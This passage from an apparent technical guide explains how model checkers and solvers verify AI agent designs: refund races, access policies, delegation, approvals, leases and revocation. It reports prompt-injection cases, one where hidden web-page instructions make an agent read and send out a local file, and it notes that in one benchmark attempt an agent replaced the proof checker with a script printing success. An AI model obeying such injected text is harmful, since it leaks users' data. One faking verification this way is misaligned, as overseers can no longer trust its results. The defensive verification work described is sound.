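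Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used Alloy to check a calendar agent with tools to list events, update them and send email. In their example, a medical appointment conflicts with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the medical reason. Their model marks each message as private or not and defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorized to receive it. Without any policies, Alloy quickly found leaks. With the policies, it found none within the search bound. It also found runs in which the agent still rescheduled an event and emailed the participants, which shows that the policies don't prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

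By default, such searches cover runs up to a fixed length. Alloy 6 can also pass a model to the checkers NuSMV or nuXmv, which cover runs of every length within the scope but may run out of memory or time.

Apalache can remove the limit on length in another way if the engineer supplies an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no single action can make false. The invariant that the shop cares about is often not inductive. For example, in the design where the payment service refuses expired calls, `AtMostOne` holds when call 1 is *done* and call 2 is *pending*, but it breaks if call 2 lands. The model never reaches this state, but checking one step in isolation cannot rule it out.

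To prove `AtMostOne` by induction, the engineer has to add supporting facts. Three are enough here: `free` is 0 or 1, `free` plus the number of *pending* or *done* calls equals 1, and no call is *late*. Apalache can then check that these facts hold initially, that every action preserves them, and that they imply `AtMostOne`. Each check involves at most one step, but together they cover runs of any length. The number of calls still has to be fixed.

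### Clocks

All of these models treat a timeout as an event that may occur at any moment. UPPAAL is a better fit when a design's safety depends on actual durations. Its models are timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and it can have a guard, which is a condition the clocks must satisfy for the transition to occur.

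In the earlier example, the payment service has a ten-second limit on the age of requests and the host waits thirty seconds. A clock *x* starts at zero when the host sends call 1. The timeout transition has the guard x = 30, and the payment transition has the guard x ≤ 10. Time is continuous, so *x* can take infinitely many values, and a checker can't list them. UPPAAL groups them into zones, which are sets of clock values that satisfy certain limits on the clocks and on the differences between clocks.

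While call 1 is pending, the zone 0 ≤ x ≤ 30 covers every possible clock value. After the timeout, the zone is x ≥ 30. No value in it satisfies x ≤ 10, so the checker rules out a late payment. If the service accepted requests up to 45 seconds old, the overlap would be 30 ≤ x ≤ 45, and the search would continue from there. Call 2 has its own clock *y*, which starts after the timeout, so the zone also includes the constraint x − y ≥ 30. Both refunds can then go through. This can happen even if the service's limit is exactly 30 seconds, because the payment can follow the timeout at the same instant.

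UPPAAL can also compute the largest value a clock can reach while a given condition holds. For a grant, this could be the latest moment money can still move after the host has stopped waiting.

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connected the language model Claude to UPPAAL through MCP, so that Claude could edit models and run checks. One of its cases was a conveyor belt that should push black boxes off and let red ones pass. A single timer measured the time until the push. When a second black box arrived, it restarted the timer, and the first box moved past the piston without being pushed off. A host that keeps one timer for all its pending calls has the same defect, because each new call cancels the previous call's timeout.

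Giving each box its own timer fixed the model, but with five black boxes the check exceeded its time limit. Declaring the boxes and timers interchangeable reduced the check to three seconds. Claude first had to replace a function that always chose the first free timer in a fixed order, because that order made the timers distinguishable.

### Probabilities

Probabilistic checkers such as PRISM and Storm can calculate how likely a double refund is when a shop can't rule it out. Their usual input is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are free choices and others happen with stated probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for making all the free choices. Both tools accept the query `Pmax=? [F "paid_twice"]`, which computes the highest probability, under any policy, of eventually reaching a state labelled "paid_twice".

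Suppose that 98% of calls land on time, 1% are slow and land after the timeout, and the network loses 1%. After a timeout, the agent can choose to retry once. A double refund requires call 1 to be slow, the agent to retry, and call 2 to land, whether on time or late. The maximum probability is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, for an agent that always retries, and the minimum is 0, for one that never does. The probability therefore stays below 1% whatever the language model chooses. Over 10,000 refunds, an agent that always retries would still make about 99 double payments.

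The result is only as accurate as the input probabilities. If 2% of calls are slow, the maximum doubles. Small errors can add up in larger models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a children's board game. With a fair die, the best strategy wins 63% of the time. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the best achievable win rate ranges from 43% to 80%.

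Logs can supply the rates for a network, but the probabilities of the language model's choices are harder to obtain. Leaving those choices free, as above, gives a bound that still holds if the language model changes. The alternative is to estimate the probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes an algorithm that samples runs of an agent and counts how often each state follows another, until the estimated probabilities are within a chosen error of the true ones with a chosen confidence. These estimates are valid only for the tasks and language model in the sample. They are not reliable against an attacker, who picks web pages deliberately.

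Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a bounded version, in which a safety rule must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over all runs of at most *k* steps. They call 1 − δ a "confidence", a term *ProbGuard* uses differently. With δ = 0.01, an agent that breaks the rule in one run out of a hundred meets their definition, even if that rate is known exactly. They did not run such a check.

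### Rules without a history

Some questions don't involve a sequence of steps. Suppose the host requires approval for refunds of $50 or more, and the payment server requires it for refunds of more than $50. An engineer can ask Z3 for an amount where the two rules differ, and it returns $50. The query needs no initial state or actions, and the answer is one request instead of a trace. If no such amount exists, the rules agree for all amounts. The same kind of query can compare two access policies, but it can't find the double refund, because each of those calls is acceptable on its own.

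### Searching or proving

The inductive argument for the repaired refund design works for any number of calls, but Apalache can check it only for a fixed number. TLAPS (the TLA+ Proof System), the proof assistant for TLA+, can check the general version. A person or a program writes the proof, and TLAPS checks every step.

Writing such proofs used to be very slow. TLC came out of an attempt to prove the correctness of a cache coherence protocol, which keeps a multiprocessor's copies of the same data consistent. Yu and colleagues report that the attempt took two person-years and about 6,000 lines of proof, and that they wanted a checker to catch false statements before anybody tried to prove them.

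Helwer argues that AI has changed the tradeoff between proof and model checking. TLA+ users could formerly choose between a full proof and a model check, which gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. Since the summer of 2026, they can instead pay for a decent chance of an automatically generated proof that a proof system can check, though people may not be able to follow it. Helwer thinks the main remaining advantages of finite-state checkers are that people understand how they work and can use their models to generate tests or check whether a recorded run was legal. Helwer expects the field to split between proofs and tests that fully control a system's execution.

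The best evidence on such proofs comes from *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 70 properties of real protocols and systems to prove, without hints about the structure of the proof. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of them in at least one of three attempts. All the attempts together cost $329, or about $11 for each property proved. The 70 properties were hard, since the benchmark retires those that agents prove easily, and most grants are much simpler than a distributed database. So Helwer is probably right that proof is now feasible for many designs that engineers would previously only have checked.

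Proofs also reveal faults that checking a small model misses. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues had an agent work on MongoDB's specification, and the agent found a violation in which one transaction used two routers with different timestamps. The existing model check had missed it because it used only one router.

But a failed proof attempt is weak evidence about the design. Most failures in TLAPS-Bench were incomplete proofs, which don't show whether the property is false or the agent just didn't find the argument. `AtMostOne` is false for the original late-call design, so no proof exists. An agent with only a proof assistant could keep trying until its budget ran out, whereas TLC returns the five steps that violate the property. The agents in TLAPS-Bench also had TLC and Apalache, and used their counterexamples to correct the statements they were trying to prove.

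First drafts of agent protocols are often wrong. Xia and colleagues had a language model write 48 protocols, and 62.5% passed TLC the first time. TLC's counterexamples guided repairs to the other 18, none of which needed more than four rounds. Counterexamples are also useful for finished designs. When Yang and colleagues removed an ordering rule from their terminal protocol, both of their checkers returned the shortest run that went wrong. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes using TLC's counterexamples as tests by replaying them against live software, with a separate check for each of 11 invariants because a combined check would stop at the first violation.

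For tool-using agents, then, a checker that returns traces is better while the design is still changing, and Helwer's argument applies mostly to designs that have already passed the checker. If the number of agents or calls is large or unknown, a proof can then remove the bounds. The proof should be checked with a fresh copy of the proof system, because in one of the attempts that Cheng and colleagues recorded, the agent had replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message.

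### Matching the question to the checker

| Design question | Checker | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Can two agents' steps occur in an order that breaks a rule? | TLC | A shortest trace (with one worker), or a pass for every state of the model |
| Does every approved refund eventually get paid? | TLC, with fairness assumptions | A trace that ends in a loop, or a pass |
| Can some amount, out of too many to list, break a spending limit? | Apalache | A trace with the amount, or a pass up to *k* steps |
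| Can some combination of agents, permissions and data cause a leak? | Alloy | An example, or a pass within the scope |
| Can a call take effect after its 30 seconds are up? | UPPAAL | A trace with limits on the timing, or a pass |
| How often will a customer get two refunds? | PRISM or Storm | A probability, and a policy that leads to it |
| Is there a single request that two rules treat differently? | Z3 | The request, or a pass for all values |
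| Does a rule hold for any number of agents? | TLAPS | A verdict on a proof that someone has to supply |

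## Permissions, delegation and approval

Many of the rules in a grant, such as which tools an agent may call or which network ports it may use, apply to one request at a time. A solver can check these rules much as Z3 compared the two refund thresholds. The engineer asks the solver to find a request that the rules allow and that reaches a forbidden resource. If none exists, the rules block every request that would reach that resource.

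### Rules for a single request

In August 2026 Google released a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a language for writing short conditions such as access rules. The verifier runs on Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that the company built it because AI agents now write and rewrite policies, and an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests without getting it right for other inputs.

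In one of Google's examples, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high one:

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The `||` means "or". The verifier reports that the condition is not always true and returns port 81 as a counterexample. The condition fails for all 944 ports from 81 to 1024, but tests on ports 22, 80 and 8080 would pass.

The verifier can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose a rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production, and an agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. In CEL, `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||` ("or"), so the production condition now applies only to port 80. The two versions differ only for port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case. This check takes little work because the old rule serves as the requirement, but any mistake in the old rule carries over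 to the new one.

Google's third example decides which programs may run on a cluster of machines. The policy has three rules, and the first one that matches a request decides it:

1. Allow a privileged program in production.
2. Allow the request if the requester is an administrator or the request has approval.
3. Refuse everything else.

The engineer adds an invariant that assumes a request has no approval and the requester isn't an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses the request. The verifier finds a violation in which a user who belongs to no groups requests a privileged production program without approval. Deleting the rule about privileged programs fixes the policy. Moving it below the approval rule would not, because an unapproved request would fail the approval rule and then match the rule about privileged programs.

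The invariant in this example is broader than its name, which refers to unapproved privileged programs in production. Its conditions don't check for privilege or production, so it would also reject a harmless rule that lets unapproved programs into a test environment. An engineer who trusted the name could waste time working out why.

A rule may call a function that the verifier has no definition for, such as one that looks up whether a supplier is trusted. If a possible fault depends on that function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". Google designed this to avoid false alarms, but a release process that blocks only on violations would let the rule through with the possible fault unresolved.

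### AWS Greenlight

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has checked access rules with solvers for more than a decade. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* names two earlier products. One shows customers who can reach which resources in their accounts, and the other determines whether a storage bucket is open to the internet through any path. AWS has also released open-source tools for checking policies written in Cedar, its language for access rules (AWS, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*).

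In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a similar service for AI agents. A team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the service then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources the agent is not approved to access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, so the agent cannot edit them.

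Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A solver can find conflicts between these rules, for example a permission that never takes effect because a prohibition always overrides it. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight also looks for sets of permissions that together allow an unintended action.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued at Greenlight's launch that small error rates add up. An agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without an error only about a third of the time. Garman said that agents using Greenlight never break their specified rules. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice, also of AWS, said that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has modelled.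 Bice's narrower claim is the right one, particularly since a language model drafts the rules. A person still has to decide whether a draft is what the company wants, even if a solver shows that it is consistent.

### Permitted calls, forbidden result

Bice gives the example of an airline's agent that must never leave a passenger stranded. Suppose the agent is permitted to make both calls needed to change a booking, one to cancel the old flight and one to book the new one. If it cancels first and the new flight then sells out, the passenger is stranded. Booking first avoids this. The cancellation request is the same in either order, so a rule based only on the current request must either allow both orders or forbid cancellation altogether.

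The calendar agent described by Doshi and colleagues fails in a similar way, but without an attacker. The user had agreed to move a meeting, and the agent was supposed to tell a colleague, Bob, about the change. The agent emailed Bob the medical reason for the move.

A filter could read each outgoing email for private details. Doshi and colleagues point out that a language model in this role may not recognize a private detail, or may block a harmless message. They instead keep track of where the data came from, and write two specifications:

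- The details of an event are private to everyone who doesn't attend it, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. Each email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
- After every update to an event, the agent must directly send one email to each attendee.

Privacy here depends on the recipient. Bob attends the meeting but not the appointment, so the email may give him the new meeting time but not the reason for the change.

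To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues propose four lists: sequences of calls to block, sequences to require, sequences to allow without asking, and sequences that need the user's confirmation. The lists can contradict each other. For example, the researchers suggest a conservative policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed events. But if the agent has to list events to find a clash, it can never send the emails that the second specification requires. This policy would pass a check for leaks alone, so it is worth also checking, as they did in Alloy, that there are runs in which the agent completes its task.

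The result also depends on how tools and their data are labelled. Under MCP, tools have only a few optional annotations, and clients are supposed to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. If a calendar server labels the appointment "public", the agent can send it to Bob without breaking any rule in the model.

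AWS also has a product for rules about sequences. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that ordinary Cedar rules cover only the current request, while rules in a related language, Dogwood, can also refer to earlier events in the session. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that uses Dogwood. It sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it.

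The history omits reads of any files that developers let the agent access directly. It also covers only one session, so a rule cannot connect a read in one session with a request in another. Handing the work to a second agent can separate the two steps in the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood's support for handoffs between agents is still on the roadmap, and AWS likewise only plans multi-agent support for Greenlight.

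### Delegation

Delegation is one agent passing some of its permissions or quota to another. The basic requirement is that the permissions an agent passes on stay within the ones it originally received. In TLA+:

```
Delegate(a, b, p) == p # {} /\ p \subseteq grant[a] /\ grant[b] = {}
                     /\ grant' = [grant EXCEPT ![b] = p]
                     /\ giver' = [giver EXCEPT ![b] = a]

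NoWidening == \A b \in Agents :
                giver[b] # "none" => grant[b] \subseteq grant[giver[b]]
```

`grant[a]` is the set of permissions agent *a* received for the task, and `giver[b]` is the agent *b* got its permissions from. `#` means "is not equal to", `\subseteq` means "is contained in" and `\A` means "for all". In *Delegate*, agent *a* passes the permissions *p* to agent *b*, which has none yet. The invariant compares each agent's permissions with those of its giver.

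If every handoff follows *Delegate*, the invariant holds, because the condition `p \subseteq grant[a]` is the invariant for the new pair of agents. The A2A standard, however, has no rule that limits the scope of a delegation. This allows the run that Zheng and colleagues found in their A2A model, in which an adversary step passes on more than an agent was granted. With the shop's agents, it could look like this:

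| Step | Shop's agent | Returns agent | Courier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | read orders, issue refunds | – | – |
| Shop's agent delegates | read orders, issue refunds | read orders | – |
| Returns agent delegates | read orders, issue refunds | read orders | read orders, issue refunds |

The courier's agent can now issue refunds, although the returns agent could only read orders. An agent can give away a permission it doesn't have because, between separate programs, a permission is usually a claim in a message or token. If the payment service accepts the returns agent's claim that the courier's agent may issue refunds, without checking which permissions the returns agent itself received, it will process those refunds.

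The courier's agent ends up with no more than the shop's agent had at the start, so an invariant that compared every agent with the first one would pass this run. `NoWidening` instead compares each agent with the agent that gave it permissions. This is also sufficient for a chain of any length, because if every handoff keeps or narrows the permissions, the last agent's permissions are within the first agent's.

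The delegating agent can't be the one that enforces the rule, because its restraint is what is in doubt. One repair is for the sink to compute the permissions itself, as the intersection of all the grants along the chain. For the courier's agent, this is

{read, refund} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, refund} = {read}.

The returns agent can still send the wider claim, but the claim has no effect. To enforce this, the sink needs the whole chain of grants and a way to verify each one, such as a signature from its issuer. A2A agents do not see each other's tools or permissions, so implementers have to build this on top of the standard.

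An agent that works for several others can wrongly use a permission from one task in another. Suppose the finance department separately lets the returns agent issue refunds. If the system keeps one pool of permissions per agent, the returns agent can pass the refund permission to the courier's agent as part of the shop's task. A check against the pool passes because the permission is there, but the shop never allowed refunds for this task. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the system has to record permissions separately for each task. The model also needs a task variable, or the checker can't find the fault.

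### What an approval covers

Approval can fail even when the person who approves pays close attention. Take two refunds, A for $80 and B for $900, and require that the shop never pays a refund more often than somebody approved it:

```
PaidAsApproved == \A r \in Refunds : paid[r] <= approvals[r]
```

Whether this holds depends on the condition for *Pay*:

| What *Pay* requires | Shortest counterexample |
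|---|---|
| Nothing, because approval is only advisory | Pay A |
| Any approval in the same session | Approve A, Pay B |
| An approval of this refund | Approve A, Pay A, Pay A |
| An approval of this refund, which the payment uses up | None |

Agent standards often recommend approval without requiring it. Under MCP, hosts *should* obtain consent but don't have to. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, makes permission optional and doesn't restrict where an agent may write files. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the five protocols they studied passed their check for explicit consent. When a standard only recommends approval, a model of the standard has to include runs without it, so the approval can't be used to prove a safety property. If a particular host requires approval, a model of that host can include it as a condition.

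An approval that covers a whole session is too broad. In the calendar example, the user agreed to move a meeting, and the agent also sent an email the user had not seen. Zheng and colleagues describe a case from Snyk Labs, a security research group, in which a user asks for a summary of a web page and hidden instructions in the page make the agent read a local file and send its contents to an attacker. The user's request is genuine, but nothing separates consent to read the page from consent to read files or send data.

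Approving a specific refund solves this only if the approval covers everything the person based the decision on. If the approval names the order but omits the amount, the agent can get approval for an $80 refund and pay $900. The check must also use the same values that reach the sink. If the host shows the person a summary but sends different arguments to the server, the approval covers only the summary.

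A reusable approval then leaves the double payment. The usual answer is a single-use token, which in TLA+ is an element that *Pay* removes from a set:

```
Pay(r) == r \in tokens
          /\ tokens' = tokens \ {r}
          /\ paid' = [paid EXCEPT ![r] = paid[r] + 1]
          /\ UNCHANGED approvals
```

*Approve* adds the refund to `tokens` and increases `approvals` by one. The payment service has to remove the token and make the payment in one indivisible step, or two copies of a request can both find the token before either removes it. An approval can also go stale before it is used, and a single-use token doesn't prevent this unless it expires.

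Narrow approvals mean more prompts, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Doshi and colleagues cite this habituation as a reason not to rely on confirmation for everything. Bice gives the example of an airline with 100,000 booking changes a day. If a person needed 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals would take about 830 hours of work a day. A more realistic design, like the shop's refund threshold, uses fixed rules for most changes and asks a person about the rest. The safety of the changes that need no approval then depends entirely on the rules.

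### When two protocols meet

In the Snyk Labs case, one server fetched a web page and the other read a file, as each was supposed to do. The system lacked a rule that text from the web must not authorize reading a file and sending it out, and neither server was responsible for that rule.

Zheng and colleagues looked for more failures of this kind with AgentThread, the system that produced their TLA+ models of single protocols. They combined these models in pairs and added actions for the bridge, the program that carries data from one protocol to the other. A list of rights limits what the bridge can do, such as writing to an agent's context or using a credential. When TLC finds a violation, this list helps identify which right made it possible.

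In the combination of MCP and A2A, the bridge is a program that uses MCP tools and coordinates other agents through A2A. TLC finds a run with these steps:

1. An MCP tool returns text that contains an attacker's instructions, and nothing removes them. For the shop, this could be a parcel-tracking page with a hidden sentence about refund permissions.
2. The text enters the bridge, which passes it on as input to an A2A task.
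3. Under the influence of that text, the bridge gives another agent more authority than its original grant included.
4. Neither protocol's records contain the complete path, because the bridge is outside the scope of both.

The full run exists only in the combined model, because the MCP model contains the first problem but no delegation, and the A2A model contains the delegation gap but no tool output that could exploit it. Zheng and colleagues did not replay this run against a real bridge.

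An engineer could break this chain at the first step by cleaning the tool's output or at the third by limiting delegation. Limiting delegation is the better choice because no filter reliably finds every instruction in ordinary text. A sink that allows only the permissions included in every grant along the delegation path blocks the wider authority, whatever the text contains. Cleaning the output is still worthwhile because the attacker can still influence how the agents use the permissions they legitimately have.

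Zheng and colleagues built eight combined models and checked 43 security requirements, which they call obligations. TLC found counterexamples to 30:

| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 |
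| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **43** | **30** |

Some failures come from intermediaries that neither end can observe, as when one MCP server relays requests to another and the first server's credentials carry over. Others occur when the two sides define consent or authority differently and the bridge between them reconciles the difference without reporting it. The two combinations with the Agent Network Protocol show the limits of that protocol's strong identity checks. The checks establish who sent a message, but the message can still contain an attacker's instructions, and a correctly identified agent can still delegate too much.

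### Which findings break a written rule

The figure of 30 out of 43 does not mean that these protocols break their own standards 30 times. Zheng and colleagues derived the 43 obligations from their own list of security concerns, and many of them go beyond anything the standards require. For single protocols, they count a failure as a violation only if the text of the standard says "must". The delegation and approval findings above compare as follows:

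| Finding | What the standard requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: a tool's output can change what the agent does | Servers must sanitize tool output | Breaks a written requirement |
| MCP: a call can go ahead without consent | Hosts should obtain consent | Falls short of a recommendation |
| A2A: a second handoff can widen permissions | Nothing | Breaks only the researchers' stricter rule |
| A2A: an agent can act without explicit consent | Nothing | Breaks only the researchers' stricter rule |
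| Agent Client Protocol: an agent can write files outside the project | Nothing; permission is optional | Breaks only the researchers' stricter rule |

The same caution applies to the 35 findings that Zheng and colleagues report for the five protocols in isolation, since that total mixes violations, missed recommendations and design gaps.

They do not break down the 30 combined failures this way, so the number that break a written requirement is unknown. It is probably small, because they found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for what happens at the bridge. The failure in the MCP and A2A run is mixed, since its first step breaks MCP's rule about sanitizing output but the wider delegation breaks no A2A rule.

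The proportion of failures also depends on which obligations were chosen. Of the 43, 31 describe possible attacks across the bridge, and 12 are controls, which check that the bridge stays within its listed rights and doesn't, for example, create its own credentials. Thirty obligations failed in total, including between 18 and 30 of the attack obligations, depending on how many controls failed. A different mix would have given a different percentage for the same protocols, so the 70% failure rate is weak evidence of how risky a typical deployment is.

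The counterexamples are still useful to someone building such a system, because an attacker can take the step that leads to the refund whether or not a standard forbids it. But who has to act depends on what the standard says. The maintainers of MCP's software can fix unsanitized output under the existing standard. Delegation through A2A needs a new rule, either in the standard or in each deployment. For the combined failures, only the company that runs the bridge can keep the original grant attached to the task and refuse any wider permissions.

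## Timeouts, revocation and late effects

A permission that was right when an agent received it can be wrong by the time a call takes effect, because it has expired, its owner has withdrawn it, or the data it covers has changed. A checker can find such faults only if the model represents time, and the simplest way to do this does not require a clock.

### Events, ticks and real-valued clocks

In the late-call model, a timeout could happen at any moment while a call was pending. *AgentRFC* treats credential expiry the same way, which is enough to find ordering faults. If a payment server checks a token in one step and pays in the next, the model checker puts the expiry between the two steps and reports a payment under an expired token. But the result is the same whether the token lasts a minute or a day, so the model doesn't help in choosing a token lifetime.

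An integer clock is a variable, say `now`, with an action that increases it by one. Suppose that only one agent at a time may change an order, and that this right runs out at the second `ends`:

```
Tick        == now < 120 /\ now' = now + 1 /\ UNCHANGED ends
MayContinue == now <= ends
MayReassign == now >= ends
```

The agent keeps working while `MayContinue` is true, and the issuer can give the right to another agent once `MayReassign` is true. Both are true when `now` equals `ends`, so two agents can hold the right at once. A model that represents expiry as an unordered event would not show this fault, because the right would be either expired or not expired, with the same status for every program. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the fault.

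The limit of 120 keeps the number of states finite. The engineer also has to stop the clock from running past deadlines that the real system is sure to meet. If the host always gives up on a call after 30 seconds, `Tick` must be impossible at second 30 until the host has given up. Otherwise the checker will return runs in which the host waits for two minutes.

A model that counts time in whole ticks leaves out anything that happens between them. Suppose an approval is valid for less than two seconds and a payment always takes more than one. A real payment can arrive after 1.5 seconds, but a model with one-second ticks has no time between 1 and 2, so no payment ever goes through and every rule about payments passes. Smaller ticks would help here, but they add more states. UPPAAL's real-valued clocks cover all the values in between.

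UPPAAL's clocks all run at the same rate, though, unlike those of real computers. A model can account for the difference by allowing a timeout to occur anywhere within a range. For example, if a computer's clock may run up to 1% fast or slow, a timer set to 60 seconds goes off after between about 59.4 and 60.6 true seconds.

### A lease that ends in time

A lease is a right that expires after a fixed time unless the holder renews it. This lets the issuer take the right back without contacting the holder, which may have crashed or lost its connection. Suppose the issuer leases the right to change an order to agent A, waits *T* seconds by its own clock, and then gives the right to agent B. Agent A has to stop changing the order before agent B gets the right, but it can only measure the time by its own clock.

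Assume that each clock advances by between 1 − ε and 1 + ε seconds per true second. In the worst case, the issuer's clock is fast and agent A's is slow. The issuer's clock then reaches *T* after T/(1+ε) true seconds. If agent A stops when its own clock has counted *L* seconds, it stops after L/(1−ε) true seconds.

Agent A starts its timer when it sends its request for the lease, which is before the issuer receives the request and starts its own. So agent A stops in time if L/(1−ε) is no more than T/(1+ε), or

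L ≤ T(1−ε)/(1+ε).

For T = 60 seconds and ε = 0.01, this is 60 × 0.99/1.01, or about 58.8 seconds. At the limit, both timers go off after about 59.4 true seconds.

It is safer for the holder to start its timer when it requests the lease than when the lease arrives. If the timer started on arrival and the reply took three seconds, agent A could go on until 62.4 seconds after the issuer started counting, three seconds after agent B may have received the right. The 1.2-second margin allows only for clock drift, not for a slow network. Agent A loses a few seconds of useful time this way, since it can't use the lease before it arrives, but the design doesn't have to assume anything about how long messages take.

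Even a correct calculation only limits when agent A sends its calls. A call sent at 58 seconds may reach the sink at 65 seconds. Whatever the value of *L*, agent A's program can also check its timer with half a second left and then freeze for a minute before sending, for example because the cloud provider moved its virtual machine.

The remaining protection is a fence at the sink. Usually the issuer numbers the leases, every call carries its lease number, and the sink refuses any number lower than the highest it has recorded. This leaves a gap if the sink records numbers only from incoming calls. Suppose agent A has lease 7 and agent B gets lease 8. If A's late call arrives before B's first call, the sink has recorded nothing higher than 7, so it accepts A's call. The issuer can close the gap by recording 8 at the sink before giving B the lease. A model without a clock is enough to find this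 fault, because the fault depends only on message order.

With the fence in place, safety no longer depends on the timers. The lease still matters for progress because it limits how long a crashed agent can block the others.

### How much a revoked token can still do

An issuer may also revoke a token to end authority early. Many servers check only the token's signature and expiry date, or reuse a recent answer from the issuer, instead of asking the issuer about each call. They can therefore keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. A model of revocation needs at least two actions, one when the issuer revokes the token and one when a server stops accepting it.

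In the worst case, the number of calls that get through after revocation is the call rate times the lifetime of the cached token. An agent that makes 5 calls a second with a token cached for 60 seconds can make 300 calls after the revocation. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that such lifetimes date from when a person did the clicking. A minute's delay allows 60 requests at one request a second and 600,000 at 10,000 a second.

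Parakhin's alternative is to limit each credential to *n* operations. The agent then has to get a new one from the authority, which refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. If the agent has used *k* operations when its access is revoked, it has *n* − *k* left, so it can never make more than *n* unauthorized calls, however fast it is. With *n* = 50, it could make at most 50 unauthorized calls instead of 300.

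The count-based limit also needs no clock in the model:

```
Init   == left = N /\ after = 0 /\ revoked = FALSE
Call   == left > 0 /\ left' = left - 1
          /\ after' = (IF revoked THEN after + 1 ELSE after)
          /\ UNCHANGED revoked
Renew  == left = 0 /\ ~revoked /\ left' = N /\ UNCHANGED <<after, revoked>>
Revoke == revoked' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED <<left, after>>
```

`left` is the number of operations left on the credential, and `after` counts the calls since the revocation. The invariant is `after <= N`. For N = 50 there are 51 states before the revocation and 1,326 after it, and TLC can check them all in a moment. The limit depends on `Renew` requiring `left = 0`. If the agent may fetch its next credential early, to avoid a pause, it can hold two at once and make up to 100 calls after the revocation.

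The method's drawback is that one operation in *n* has to pause for a renewal, which is 2% of operations for n = 50 and 10% for n = 10.

Parakhin simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per tick:

| Method | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|
| Token that expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Server that checks again every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Authority that announces revocations at once, with a network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
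| Credential for 50 operations | 50 |

These numbers match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent calls at a constant rate, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems. In a second scenario, with slower agents in a chain of delegation, a limit of 60 operations led to 32.3 unauthorized calls on average, slightly more than the 29.9 with a token that expired after 120 ticks. A slow agent takes a long time to use up its operations. At one call an hour, a 50-operation credential can remain usable for two days after it is revoked. A credential should therefore have both an operation limit and an expiry time, which keeps the number of unauthorized calls to at most the smaller of *n* and the call rate times the lifetime.

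The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50 operations each can perform 500 in total. As Parakhin notes, an agent under an attacker's control can choose the 50 most harmful operations, which for the shop could mean 50 refunds.

Revocation doesn't erase what an agent has already read, either. Tallam (2026) asks in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* what should happen to an agent's results if the agent loses access to the underlying data halfway through a task. A model can only address this if it records which data each result came from, as in the privacy rules for the calendar agent.

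### Approvals that no longer fit the effect

Even if a server checks every call with the issuer, the answer can be out of date by the time the server acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case the product did something that the approval or policy didn't cover.

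In five of the 17 advisories, something had changed since the approval. In one, OpenClaw would run an approved command even if someone had since rewritten the script it called. In another, it carried out a queued action after the owner had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never matched the effect. For instance, a dialog in Cursor showed a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is a good guide to the kinds of fault that occur but not to how common they are.

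*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a similar flaw in early versions of Claude Code, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

A subtler fault can occur when the server checks several facts and every one of them is current. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves on to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it:

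| | Ticket version it was for | Still live? |
|---|---|---|
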